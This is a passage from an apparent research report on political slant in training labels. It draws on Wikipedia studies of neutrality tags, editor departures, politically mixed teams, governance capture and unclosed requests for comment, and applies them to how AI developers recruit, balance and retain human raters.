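This shows where the fall in average slant came from, but not why later articles leaned less. The year an article began still predicted its slant when Greenstein and Zhu controlled for topic, so a shift towards blander subjects is unlikely to be the whole reason. They mention two other possibilities, that the mix of contributors had changed and that contributors had come to understand the neutrality policy differently. If the second is right, Wikipedia's rules reduced slant by influencing people before they wrote.

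A developer can bring the net slant of a collection of training text to zero in the same way, by adding right-leaning documents until they offset the left-leaning ones. But if the added documents are about trade and the original ones about civil rights, a model will still learn about each subject from slanted text.

### Tags on disputed articles

Editors who think an article breaks the NPOV policy can tag it. The tag shows readers a banner saying that the article's neutrality is in dispute, and adds the article to a public list where other editors can find it. *Mind Your POV* (Pavalanathan, Han and Eisenstein, 2018) examined whether tags improve the articles and whether corrections teach the people who wrote the offending text to write more neutrally.

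They took articles that were on the list in early 2013 and found the revision in which each first received a tag. About 1,700 had enough later revisions for the main analysis. In each revision, they counted words from ten lists that linguists and Wikipedia's editors associate with biased writing. One was Wikipedia's "words to watch", such as "fortunately" and "notable". Others contained positive words, negative words, strongly subjective words and hedges.

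Their method, an interrupted time series, compares the trend before an event with the trend after it:

Y = b₀ + b₁T + b₂X + b₃TX

Y is the share of the text's words that come from a given list. T counts the revisions, and X is 0 before the tag and 1 after it. The slope b₁ captures any trend from before the tag, b₂ allows for a sudden jump, and b₃ measures how much the slope changed. For articles, Pavalanathan and her colleagues looked at b₃, because a banner stays in place and should work gradually.

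The slope turned downwards for nine of the ten lists. Over 40 revisions, strongly subjective words fell by 8.7%, words to watch by 5.4% and verbs for reporting speech by 1.9%. Use of words on the tenth list, verbs and adjectives like "regret" and "odd" that presuppose a fact, didn't change significantly.

The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the tag. That is doubtful, because editors usually add a tag when an argument has broken out, and the argument may bring in people who would have improved the article anyway. Pavalanathan and colleagues excluded 47 articles whose tagger went on to edit them, but had no comparison group of similar untagged articles. On the other hand, every article in the sample still had a tag in 2013, so the sample leaves out disputes that editors had already resolved.

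The word lists also cover only tone. An article could give one party's case three times the space it deserves without using any of the listed words.

To measure the effect on editors, Pavalanathan and colleagues found revisions described as neutrality corrections and identified who had written the corrected passages. They compared what 4,378 of these editors wrote in up to 40 edits before the correction and 40 after it, looking for an abrupt change in word use at the correction. The editors used positive, negative, strongly subjective and weakly subjective words less often afterwards. Their use of words from the other six lists, including Wikipedia's own "words to watch", did not change significantly. A talk-page conversation at the time of the correction made a detectable difference only to the use of negative words.

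So the articles improved more clearly than the writers did. Pavalanathan and colleagues suggest that editors who specialise in cleaning up articles were responsible for much of the improvement. They also note that Wikipedia doesn't directly notify people when someone corrects their text for neutrality. Similarly, if a senior reviewer corrects a rater's labels without telling the rater, the finished labels improve, but the rater can easily repeat the same mistakes in the next batch.

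Corrections did not generally drive editors away. Editors with fewer than 250 previous edits became more active in the two months after a correction, and experienced editors slightly less so. These results cover only people who were already editing regularly, and mostly the effect of a single correction, so repeated corrections might affect editors differently.

### Editors who cross party lines

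Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2016), in *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators*, measured the slant of 2.9 million contributors to about 70,000 political articles. They defined a contributor's slant as the average change that their edits made to an article's slant, so someone who replaced "death tax" with "estate tax" would count as Democratic. By this measure, 92.6% of contributors had no slant, mostly because few edits touch a partisan phrase.

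Contributors with a slant were 8% more likely to edit an article that leaned the other way than one that leaned their own way. In a simple model of why this would matter, opinions range from −0.4 to 0.4, and an article's slant is the average of all the opinions contributed to it. If people join only articles they already agree with, the first contribution decides the side, and the article settles at about −0.2 or 0.2. If they join only articles they disagree with, each contribution pulls the average back, and the article settles near zero. An article can therefore become neutral without any editor changing their mind.

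This process requires editors from both sides to keep contributing. If everyone with an opinion above zero left, only the Democratic side could add to a Democratic-leaning article, and the article would drift towards −0.2.

The measure produces some of the crossing pattern by itself. If a vandal deletes the whole text of an article that scores −0.25, its score rises to zero, and that change of 0.25 makes the vandal count as a Republican who chose a Democratic article. Three-quarters of contributors edited only once, so their scores depend entirely on one change, and the pattern was stronger among them. It also held among the most active tenth, whose scores depend less on any single edit, so this flaw may not account for all of it.

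Greenstein and colleagues also report that contributors became more moderate with experience. Their average bias fell by 0.0002 for each year they stayed. This decline is tiny partly because most edits contain no partisan phrases. A decline also appeared when the researchers used only data up to 2005, so an ageing list of phrases is unlikely to be the cause.

Another of their results looks far more dramatic but may be due to chance. They split each contributor's time on Wikipedia in half and found that over 70% of those who leaned to one side in the first half were neutral in the second. But partisan phrases are rare, so an editor who happened to change one in the first half may simply not have come across another. One could check this by running the comparison backwards. If 70% of the editors who were slanted in their second half had been neutral in their first, the result would reflect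 chance rather than moderation.

Democratic-leaning contributors made about one and a half times as many edits as Republican-leaning ones. In a simulation based on year-to-year changes, Republican-leaning contributors took about a year longer to become neutral. Greenstein and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Republican-leaning contributors making fewer edits and partly to the topics they chose.

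### Editors who leave

The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argues that Wikipedia changed because the people on one side of its disputes left. His subject is fringe views, by which he means pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and extremism. He took 63 articles on topics that people have linked to such views, in fields from health and climate to abortion and history, and classified the opening section of each as it stood at the end of every year up to 2020. He used five steps:

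| Step | Steinsson's name for it | What the opening section does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fringe normalization | Presents the fringe view without criticism |
| 2 | Teach the controversy | Presents an open dispute between two sides |
| 3 | False balance | Emphasises the critics' expertise and evidence, but lets the fringe side rebut them |
| 4 | Identification of the fringe view | Makes clear that the critics are the overwhelming majority, with some space for the fringe side |
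| 5 | Proactive fringe-busting | States the critics' position as fact and gives the fringe side no space |

No article moved towards step 1, and the general trend was towards step 5. The early article on homeopathy reported what advocates and critics said. By 2020 its first line called homeopathy "a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine". Newer articles tended to start closer to step 5.

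To explain the trend, Steinsson used process tracing, which means examining a sequence of events to see whether each led to the next. He read archived talk pages, noticeboards and disciplinary cases, and sorted editors into those who opposed fringe views and those who were more lenient towards them.

Both camps could appeal to the neutrality policy because it was ambiguous. The anti-fringe camp won some important early disputes. The Arbitration Committee ruled on conduct in cases about climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006, and it mainly sanctioned editors from the other camp. Experienced editors then wrote guidelines on reliable sources and fringe theories, which helped the anti-fringe camp in later arguments.

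Each victory made the next one easier because the editors who stayed gained experience, and experienced editors know the rules better and are more likely to become administrators. The larger side also had an advantage in edit wars, since three editors can each undo a change once, while a lone opponent has to restore it three times and risks a penalty. Some editors on the losing side kept fighting and were banned, some left or edited less, and some adapted to the new interpretation of the policy.

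Steinsson then checked whether this pattern extended beyond his 63 articles. He sampled hotly contested votes on how the neutrality policy applied to fringe topics, grouped the participants by how they had voted, and looked up what happened to them afterwards. Those who had taken the more lenient side left at a higher rate. He adds that many of these departing editors had been highly prolific, unlike many of the anti-fringe editors who left.

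Some departing editors explained on their own pages why they left. One, with about 65,000 edits, complained of a liberal bias and blamed it on unequal treatment by administrators and the number of editors on each side of contested articles. Another, who had organised Wikipedia's project on conservatism, retired in 2012, came back briefly in 2018 and retired again. Steinsson found that editors outside this camp gave different reasons for leaving.

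He argues that the shocks of 2016, such as Donald Trump's election, came too late to explain a change already well under way. He considers new editors an unlikely cause because established ones could teach them the prevailing rules or push them out. He accepts that some editors' attitudes changed, but many in both camps voted the same way for years.

The order of events is the strongest part of his case, since Wikipedia's public logs record who edited, who was banned and when. His sorting of editors is harder to check. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, points out that his published data include article ratings but not how he classified each editor. It also objects that he gave little justification for grouping "conservatism" with conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. An editor who wanted gentler coverage of a Republican senator and one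 who believed in homeopathy could therefore be counted in the same group when they left.

Departures of this kind can't explain the fall in Greenstein and Zhu's index. Most of that fall came by 2003, before the rulings and guidelines that Steinsson considers important. If conservative editors left in disproportionate numbers, articles should also have become more Democratic, but the index moved from the Democratic side towards zero. The Signpost notes this tension between the two studies. Both can be right, because the index stops in January 2011 and because an article can call homeopathy a pseudoscience without using any phrase that divides the parties in Congress.

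### Sanger's objection

Larry Sanger, who wrote the original neutrality rule, considers the same change an abandonment of the rule. He says NPOV was meant to include a broad range of perspectives and report on a controversy, leaving readers to judge. By that standard, an article at step 5 has taken a side. Jimmy Wales was more relaxed about reinterpretation and said in 2006 that the community gives the term its meaning over time.

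Sanger regards his ban in June 2026 as part of the pattern. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*, he said that a mob had blocked him for trying to bring in "an intellectually diverse group of thinkers and editors". Wikipedia's rule against canvassing does make it hard for a shrinking side to rebuild its numbers by inviting people, but it also stops a large side from calling in more supporters. Without the rule, the outcome of a dispute would depend even more on which side could mobilise more people.

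Conservative critics can also cite Rozado's sentiment scores, but those come from a single year, so they can't show that the gap between left and right grew as editors departed.

Sanger and Steinsson largely agree about what happened to the text but disagree about what neutrality means. The merits of each position vary with the subject. The early homeopathy article gave two sides similar standing although medical research overwhelmingly favoured one, so the later article is an improvement by the standard of due weight. Sanger's case is stronger on politics, where disputes are often about values or which label to use, and the choice of reliable sources is contested. Steinsson himself writes that the result has "the perception of a liberal bent in U.S. politics".

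Counting departures separately for defenders of homeopathy and for conservative editors with no interest in pseudoscience would help to settle the matter. If both groups left at similar rates, Wikipedia lost political dissent along with bad science. If the conservative editors mostly stayed, Steinsson's account would be much less troubling for neutrality.

Steinsson's mechanism needs only two camps, early victories for one of them and an easy way for the other to leave, so it doesn't guarantee that the better-informed side wins. The Signpost notes that his comparisons include cases where the winning side is further to the right, such as illiberal European governments that may grow stronger as their critics emigrate.

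### Why raters might come to agree

Rising agreement among a developer's raters does not by itself show that its guidelines are working, because agreement also rises when dissenters leave. Suppose that ten raters split six to four over the voter identification answer, and a year later nine of the developer's ten raters call it slanted. The chance that two raters picked at random agree has risen from 47% to 80%. Three of the four dissenters may have changed their minds, or they may have left and the developer may have hired three people who side with the majority.

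A developer may also cause departures by dropping raters who often disagree with the majority. If it treats their disagreement as a sign of careless work, it will remove some raters who were careless and some who held a minority view. Removing either group will raise agreement, and a reward model trained on the remaining labels will predict the majority's preferences with more confidence than the full set of labels would justify.

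The developer can separate these causes if it knows who gave each answer. Let A be the share of all raters who call an answer slanted, and S the same share among only those who were present in both years. Then

A(new) − A(old) = [S(old) − A(old)] + [S(new) − S(old)] + [A(new) − S(new)].

The first bracket is the effect of people leaving, the second the effect of people changing their answers, and the third the effect of newcomers. In a panel of 100 raters, for example, 60 call an answer slanted. Over the year 40 raters leave and nobody joins. Of the 60 who remain, 51 (85%) called the answer slanted the first time and 54 (90%) do now. The panel's share has risen 30 points, from 60% to 90%. Departures account for 25 of those points and changed answers for the other five.

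This calculation requires the same people to rate the same answer twice, so the developer has to mix some old items into new batches. It also has to keep a stable anonymous code for each rater, and every original judgement with its date and the version of the guidelines in force at the time. If a rater revises a judgement after a discussion, the developer should keep both judgements.

Even a rater who stays and changes an answer may not have been persuaded. Some of the editors in Steinsson's study adapted to a reading of the policy that they had opposed, and a rater who fears losing work has a reason to do the same. Different records would point to different causes:

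| Cause of rising agreement | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | The same raters change their answers to repeated items, even in private, and can explain why |
| Going along with the majority | The same raters change their answers when it affects their standing, but not in private |
| Dissenters leaving | The remaining raters answer as before, and those who left had disagreed more often |
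| Dissenters being dropped | The same pattern, but the developer ended the work and gave low agreement as its reason |
| Clearer guidelines | Answers shift soon after a new version, among raters of differing political views |

When a rater leaves, the developer should record whether the person resigned or was dismissed, who decided, and how often a reviewer overruled that person's labels. It should also keep the rater's results on items with an undisputed answer, such as whether a passage mentions a tax. A rater who gets those right but often dissents on political items is probably not careless, and dropping that person removes a point of view from the labels.

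## Do politically mixed groups write or label better than uniform ones?

A group that loses its dissenters will agree more easily, but its work may get better or worse. Wikipedia articles written by politically mixed groups of editors tend to have somewhat higher quality. The advantage is much smaller than the best-known figure suggests, and it is in general quality, which is not the same as neutrality. Annotators' politics and identity affect the labels they give. It is harder to show whether a mixed panel's labels are better, because contested items have no agreed answer to check them against.

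### Measuring editors' politics

The main evidence comes from *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019), which covers about 233,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science as they stood in December 2016. Shi and his colleagues inferred each editor's politics from where the editor wrote. They used Wikipedia's own categories to pick out 10,909 articles connected with American conservatism and 10,038 connected with American liberalism. Then they counted the bytes (roughly, the characters) that each of 605,359 editors had added to each set. An editor's score starts from

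p = (X + a) / (K + a + b)

where K is the number of bytes the editor added to political articles and X is the number that went to conservative ones. The constants a and b pull people who have written little towards the middle. Shi and colleagues then stretched p onto a scale from −1, for someone who writes only about liberal subjects, to 1, for someone who writes only about conservative ones.

Suppose a and b are both 1,000. An editor who added 50 bytes, all to conservative articles, has a p of 0.51 and a final score of 0.02. An editor who added 8,000 bytes to the same articles has a p of 0.9 and a final score of 0.8.

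The score depends on which subjects a person edits and ignores what they write. A liberal who spends years adding criticism to the article on Rush Limbaugh, the conservative radio host, would count as a conservative. This could happen often, since Greenstein and colleagues found that contributors with a slant were slightly more likely to edit articles with the opposite slant.

Shi and colleagues call their measure "fundamentally indirect" and checked it with two surveys. In the first, 118 editors replied, and 28 of them lived in the United States and gave an answer that placed them closer to one party. Among those 28, the correlation between score and stated party was 0.35, so the score accounts for about 12% of the variation. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.6. In the second survey, which asked about ideology instead of party, the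 correlation was 0.25 among 41 people.

### What the odds ratio means

Shi and colleagues treated everyone who had edited an article as a team and defined the team's polarisation as the variance of its members' scores, or the average squared distance from the team's mean. A team of four editors with scores of −0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has a polarisation of 0.04, which is also the variance across all editors of political articles, while a team with scores of −1, −1, 1 and 1 has a polarisation of 1.

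The study measured quality with a program trained on grades that Wikipedia's editors had given to articles, on a six-step scale from "stub" to "featured article". A regression estimated how the odds of a higher grade changed with polarisation, holding fixed the article's length, its numbers of edits and editors, the editors' average experience, and how far the team as a whole leaned to one side.

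| Subject | Odds ratio for a rise of 1 in polarisation | Odds ratio for a rise of 0.048 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 18.88 | 1.15 |
| Social issues | 2.06 | 1.04 |
| Science | 1.79 | 1.03 |

The middle column shows the published estimates. The text of both the 2017 preprint and the accepted manuscript gives 18.57 for politics and 1.90 for science, but the discrepancy is too small to matter. If a political article had an even chance of reaching a given grade, multiplying its odds by 18.88 would raise that chance to 95%.

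But a rise of 1 in polarisation would take a team from complete uniformity to an even split between the two extremes. That rise is 25 times the variance of the whole population of political editors, and larger than the full range among the teams (0 to 0.822). A more realistic rise is 0.048, the standard deviation of polarisation across articles. Its odds ratio is the original 18.88 to the power of 0.048, or 1.15, which would raise the article's even chance to about 53%.

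The averages for each grade give a similar figure. Teams behind political stubs had a mean polarisation of 0.042 and teams behind featured articles 0.102, a difference that multiplies the odds by 1.19. Mixed teams produced better political articles on average, but quoting the figure of 18.88 without its unit greatly exaggerates how much better they were.

Teams that leaned to one side overall had lower grades. In politics, a team whose average score was 0.1 away from the centre had about 11% lower odds of a higher grade than a centred one. This result depends on the score used. When Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a score that gave less weight to articles that attract editors of every kind, such as the one on Ronald Reagan, polarised teams still had an advantage, but teams that leaned to one side no longer had lower grades.

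The quality grades are only moderately accurate. The program matched editors' grades 62.9% of the time and was within one step 90.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues did not measure slant, so their results can't show that mixed teams write more neutral articles. The political scores also cover a minority of editors: 26% of those who worked on political articles, 4.3% on science and 1.5% on social issues.

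The data also cannot show that mixing editors causes the improvement. Editors choose their articles, and those willing to work alongside opponents may be unusually patient or skilled. A team can have a high variance only if some members have written a great deal about politics, because casual editors score near zero. Part of the advantage may therefore come from committed writers, whatever their views, although the regression adjusts for how many edits the team's members had made.

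### What mixed teams do on talk pages

Shi and colleagues analysed the discussions on 205,744 talk pages to find out how a mixed team might produce a better article. Polarised teams debated more and used less abusive language, according to a program that detects harassment. Compared with the least polarised third of teams, the most polarised third covered a 5.6% narrower range of topics and used a 23.4% more diverse vocabulary. This would be consistent with people arguing at length about a few disputed points, with each side using its own terms for them.

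Polarised teams also cited Wikipedia's policies more often, above all its rules on neutrality and original research. Shi and colleagues suggest that shared rules help opponents work together. But in their model, where polarisation improves an article by changing the discussion, appeals to policies and guidelines accounted for only 6% of the total effect. Narrower debate accounted for 37%, calmer language for 22%, longer debate for 20% and more varied wording for 16%. The 6% figure may understate the value of rules, since editors can follow a policy without naming it, and fewer than one talk page in ten mentioned a policy at all.

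The model fits the data rather poorly. Its comparative fit index, a standard measure on which 1 is perfect, is 0.78, and researchers usually look for at least 0.9. The model also assumes that the mix of editors shapes the debate and that the debate shapes the article. But a famous subject could attract editors from both sides, long arguments and good writers without any of these causing the others.

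Some editors who answered the surveys described the process similarly. One recalled a dispute over the word "refugee" that ended with "legal arguments that would convince an impartial observer". Another said that a bitter conflict had improved an article on homosexuality. Conflicts between a lone editor and a like-minded group went worse and often ended in bans.

### Capture by insiders

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of like-minded administrators controlled the whole Croatian Wikipedia and filled it with far-right accounts of history. Its article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp where Croatia's fascist regime murdered Serbs, Jews and Roma during the Second World War, called it a "collection and labor camp". Editors who objected had their changes undone and their accounts blocked.

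The Serbian Wikipedia began in February 2003, the same month as the Croatian one, in a closely related language and with a similar risk of nationalist editing, yet it largely escaped capture by nationalist editors. To find out why, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) interviewed 15 people, including five Croatian and four Serbian editors, for *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*.

Their interviewees described different ways of choosing leaders. One of the Serbian edition's founders made anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and gave those who stayed for two months the power to appoint others. On the Croatian edition, one man was for a time practically the only active user with that power. A second administrator set up private channels on Discord and Telegram and installed friends in key posts. Two of those friends got access to the technical data that Wikipedia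 uses to catch people running several accounts, and one later fabricated such data to protect him.

The two editions shared Wikipedia's core principles, including neutrality, but they did not have the same rules on how administrators could use their powers.

| | Croatian Wikipedia | Serbian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly active editors since 2016 | 181 | 318 |
| Route to becoming an administrator | Personal ties to the inner circle | Open to newcomers from early on |
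| Procedure for removing an administrator | None written down by June 2021 | Written, with conditions on who may vote |
| Policy on blocking accounts | Still a proposal in October 2022 | Detailed |
| Political mix, according to Serbian editors | A like-minded clique | Liberals and right-wingers, "like 50-50" |

Administrators of the Croatian Wikipedia applied its rules selectively. One cited a policy against hate speech when he blocked an editor who had complained of the site's far-right bias. Others repeatedly deleted material on gay and transgender subjects over points of language or style. A neutrality policy gives little protection when the people accused of breaking it also interpret it and decide who may complain.

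The comparison can't separate the effect of a political mix from the effects of open recruitment, written limits on power or a larger community. These factors may depend on one another, because open recruitment lets in people with different views, who then have a reason to want limits on administrators. The evidence that the Serbian edition was evenly split comes from a few participants' recollections. Kharazian and colleagues also note that two former Croatian administrators said to have played key roles did not respond to interview requests.

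An AI developer could create the same weakness by accident. If its senior reviewers choose new reviewers, handle complaints about their own decisions and decide which labels count as mistakes, a few people with similar views can control the labels without changing the guidelines. A balanced panel of raters would not prevent this if the senior reviewers could overrule it.

### How raters' backgrounds change labels

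Much of the early work on raters' backgrounds dealt with offensive language. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues examined how raters' beliefs and identities affect what they label as toxic. DICES (2023), a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, treated disagreement between raters as information instead of error. PRISM (2024) gathered feedback on language models from people in many countries. Stray, Yang and colleagues explain in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) that PRISM is of limited use for studying slant because each participant wrote their own questions and the data do not include participants' positions on political issues. Researchers therefore can't use it to see how opposing sides judge the same answer.

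Newer experiments have recruited people with this comparison in mind. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a model's answers to prompts related to gender. The researchers tried to balance participants' political views, gender, age and ethnicity. Conservatives rated the answers 27.9% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Political views made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping.

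Other divisions were sometimes larger. Black participants rated the answers 58% more sensitive than White participants did, and men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they most likely describe the odds of a higher rating rather than the gap in points.

The differences carried over into models. Ali and colleagues trained separate copies of several language models on ratings from different groups, using the same number of ratings from each. Copies trained on liberals' ratings improved 5 percentage points more on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings.

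Political posts can divide raters more sharply. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 34 American crowd workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. They measured the link between raters' ideology and each label with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (one fully determines the other). It was 0.27 for "speculation", 0.17 for "hate speech" and 0.06 for "conspiracy". Raters further to the right were more likely to apply the hate speech label. The guidelines may have contributed to this, because they counted false statements that damage a person's reputation as hate speech, and in an election raters may disagree about which statements are false.

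This evidence is thin, since only three of the 34 workers were Republicans and six called themselves conservative. Wang and colleagues treated about 3,000 judgements as independent in their tests, but each worker supplied around 88 of them. One or two people with unusual habits could therefore produce an apparent difference between parties.

Raters seem to divide more consistently by ethnicity when judging toxicity. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined several sets of labels for items on which raters had split into camps. In every set except Sap's, the split was linked to the raters' ethnicity. The effect of age varied between sets.

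Stray and colleagues came closest to measuring how politics affects judgements of slant. They recruited 7,434 Americans and asked each for a position on four of 20 disputed issues, such as whether abortion should be legal. Each person then rated one AI answer on each of those issues without knowing which model had written it. The usual answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval on average from the liberal side, while Grok's did not.

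In a study by Stray and colleagues, people who disagreed about an issue still often approved of the same answer. When the researchers had GPT write one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs, average approval on the two sides differed by less than 5%. The study measured neutrality by both sides' approval, so it doesn't show whether the answers gave each view its due weight.

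The study does show that a mixed panel can reveal political differences in ratings, which a uniform panel can't. If every rater had been a liberal, the researchers could have measured how well liberals liked each answer, but they couldn't have discovered that the other side liked it less.

### Opponents who share a text and raters who never meet

Wikipedia has only one article on each subject, so an editor who wants to change what it says about climate change has to deal with the other people editing that article. Shi and colleagues think this is partly why opponents cooperate there. They also suggest that much of editors' motivation may come from bias, because people with no strong view have little reason to work on a disputed page. The leading editor of Hillary Clinton's article estimated spending 15 hours a week protecting it from vandals.

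Hired raters don't have the shared text or the motive that Wikipedia's editors have, and they usually work alone. Every way that polarisation appeared to improve Wikipedia's articles depended on discussion, so none of them can work for raters who never talk. Raters are also assigned their items, and Shi and colleagues warn that randomly assigned mixed teams might not outperform uniform ones.

Recruitment can directly change the total number of votes for a label, even if nobody changes their mind. Six of ten raters called the answer on voter identification slanted. Suppose that 80% of people who support identification laws find it slanted, and 40% of people who oppose them do. A panel of 50 supporters and 50 opponents will then produce 60 votes for "slanted". A panel of 20 supporters and 80 opponents will produce 48, which reverses the majority verdict.

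An even panel isn't automatically right, but a developer who sets quotas at least chooses the balance deliberately. Without quotas, the balance depends on the labour market. Wang and colleagues selected workers for their experience and approval ratings, and ended up with 14 Democrats and three Republicans.

### Which groups to balance

A developer can't balance a panel on every trait. Two political sides, two genders and four ethnic groups already make 16 combinations, and two raters from each would mean 32 people per item. One rater per group is too few, because that person's quirks would look like the group's opinion. *Are we chasing ghosts?* had to leave out groups that never had more than one rater on a disputed item.

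The way people are divided into groups therefore has to depend on the question. For the voter identification answer, the relevant division is between supporters and opponents of such laws. Party is a rougher guide, since some Democrats support the laws and some Republicans don't. Stray and colleagues sorted people by issue for this reason, and found that the models' lean varied across issues.

The relevant raters for insults aimed at a group are its members. *ModelCitizens* (2025) contains 40,000 toxicity labels on posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black Americans, with half from members of the group and half from outsiders. But members also disagree with each other, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that sorting raters into insiders and outsiders misses much of the variety within a community, particularly over slurs that some members have reclaimed.

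Ali and colleagues also found limited agreement within political groups. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Two conservatives picked at random could easily disagree about an answer, so one conservative can't represent conservatives in general.

Some questions require knowledge more than balance. Stray and colleagues limited their study to disputes about values. They would ask people whether they favour a carbon tax, but not whether the climate is changing. A panel split evenly between doctors and defenders of homeopathy would recreate the false balance that Wikipedia's editors spent years removing. In the voter identification answer, someone who can check the evidence needs to assess the claim that impersonation is rare, while a mixed panel can reasonably judge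 how much space each side's arguments get.

### Recruiting by viewpoint and protecting raters

To balance a panel by viewpoint, a developer has to ask people for their views, and asking may affect the results. Raters who learn they were hired as conservatives may start to answer as they think a conservative should. Applicants may also misstate their views to qualify for paid work. A developer can reduce both problems by recruiting a large general pool, asking everyone about several issues, and assigning items afterwards. It could also ask the political questions in a separate session, so they aren't fresh in raters' minds during rating.

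Raters also take a risk when they disclose their politics. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of labelled toxic comments, lists each rater's age band, gender, country, native language, political leaning, religion and sexuality in one table, and their job or degree programme in another. Each language has only a few raters, so a colleague or fellow student could probably recognise some of them. By contrast, Kharazian and colleagues described their interviewees' roles only in groups, because so few people had held some of the posts that details would have identified them.

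Developers need some of this information to tell whether dissenters are leaving a panel, but they don't need to collect all of it or publish individual answers. For the voter identification item, it is enough to store each rater's position on that issue under a code, keep the list linking codes to names separately, and publish results only for groups large enough to hide any individual. Reviewers who decide on pay or dismissal should not see the political answers, since they could use them to remove people recruited for their different views.

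## Does open dispute improve a label?

Members of a politically balanced panel still vote without hearing why others disagree. In several experiments, raters became more accurate when they exchanged reasons before giving a final answer, but most of the questions had right answers that raters could demonstrate with a good argument. It is much less certain that exchanging reasons improves a label like "slanted". Open dispute can also fail to produce a decision. On English Wikipedia between 2011 and 2017, about a third of the questions that editors put to the wider community lapsed without anyone closing them.

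### A dispute from first edit to arbitration

Suppose Wikipedia's article on voter identification reports that proven cases of impersonation are rare. An editor adds that supporters of identification laws think most cases go undetected. A second editor removes the sentence and types "undue weight" in the edit summary, a short note stored with the change. The two then discuss it on the article's talk page, a pattern editors call "bold, revert, discuss".

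If two editors discuss a dispute and cannot agree, they can ask a third for an opinion. Larger groups can go to the dispute resolution noticeboard, where volunteers moderate disputes that look simple enough to settle quickly. According to *I Beg to Differ* (2021), a study of disagreement in online conversations, editors must show that they have recently discussed the matter at length before a volunteer will mediate.

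An editor can also open a request for comment at any point by writing a question, such as whether the article should mention undetected impersonation. A program called Legobot lists the question by topic and alerts a random selection of editors who have volunteered to comment. The discussion stays open for 30 days by default, and people may argue, vote or both.

An editor who took no part can then read the whole discussion and close it with a summary that states the outcome. Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions explains why some types of argument are stronger than others. Anyone who thinks the closer got it wrong can object on the closer's talk page, go to the administrators' noticeboard, or put the question to the community again later.

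The Arbitration Committee gets involved only if an editor misbehaves. For example, if the second editor kept deleting the sentence after a closer had ruled that it should stay, the committee could bar that editor from the subject.

After a dispute over a Wikipedia sentence ends, anyone can look up who added the sentence, who removed it and why, what editors outside the dispute thought, and how the editor who closed the discussion weighed their arguments. A developer that takes a majority vote of ten raters has only the vote count, such as six to four.

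### Requests that nobody closes

*Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) reports what happened to 7,087 requests for comment that editors opened on English Wikipedia from 2011 to 2017. Jane Im led the study and released the data as *rfc.sql* (2018).

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor closed it with a written summary | 4,086 | 57.7% |
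| Somebody ended it informally, for example because everyone agreed | 672 | 9.5% |
| It went stale, and Legobot removed it from the lists | 2,329 | 32.9% |

The last row somewhat overstates the failures. The researchers read 40 unclosed requests and found four in which people agreed so clearly that a formal close seemed unnecessary. In two of those, the bot removed the tag because nobody else had, and the study used removal by the bot to identify stale requests.

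More often, the question itself caused the trouble. Of the 40 requests, 22 contained comments about the request itself, and in 14 of these commenters complained about the person who had opened it, for instance because the question was vague or favoured one side. Annotation guidelines can also be vague or favour one side.

Ten of Wikipedia's most frequent closers gave the researchers further reasons why requests go unclosed. Some requests attracted too little interest. Others were so long and tangled that nobody wanted to work out what people had said, and most of the ten had spent several hours on their hardest cases. Three left very heated disputes to closers with more authority. One who had closed a dispute between two large factions later applied for a post on the site, and people cited the decision against them. Closers are volunteers and can pick the easy cases, so the most divisive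 questions may well wait longest.

Stale requests are also hard to predict. A program that used 61 facts about each request predicted whether it would go stale with 75% accuracy, compared with 67% for always guessing that it wouldn't. Dario Taraborelli, director of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, told MIT News (*Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*) that participants' experience and the length of the discussion were strong predictors of a timely close.

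Even requests that got a formal close took 46 days on average, and 17 of those days were spent waiting for a closer after the last comment. Altogether, 759 editors closed requests. More than half of them closed only one, and the busiest closed 352, about 9% of the total.

These figures stop in 2017, and the process has shrunk since. According to Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/FAQ*, editors opened about two requests a day in 2024, down from three before 2021. Other communities also depend on a few closers. Gao and Ji (2026), in *Who Decides What Stays and Why*, examined 47,030 discussions about deleting articles from Chinese Wikipedia. Hundreds of editors took part each year, but a small and shrinking group made the final decisions.

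Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, stores facts as separate database entries, so it resembles a set of labels more closely than an encyclopedia does. Its editors have a place to argue, but *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) notes that they quite commonly vote without giving a reason, and that it is unclear how they decide whether to close a discussion or leave it open.

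A developer can solve the shortage of closers by paying people to close discussions, but it still has to decide what happens to an item when a discussion ends without agreement.

### Experiments with raters who exchange reasons

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) adapted Wikipedia's talk pages to paid annotation. Workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a person had lived in a place. This is harder than it sounds because, under the official rules, a national politician counts as living in the country, but working in a city doesn't show that someone lives there.

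Each worker first answered alone, and some then wrote a justification. A later worker who gave the opposite answer saw the justification and could then keep or change their own answer. The workers never talked to each other directly.

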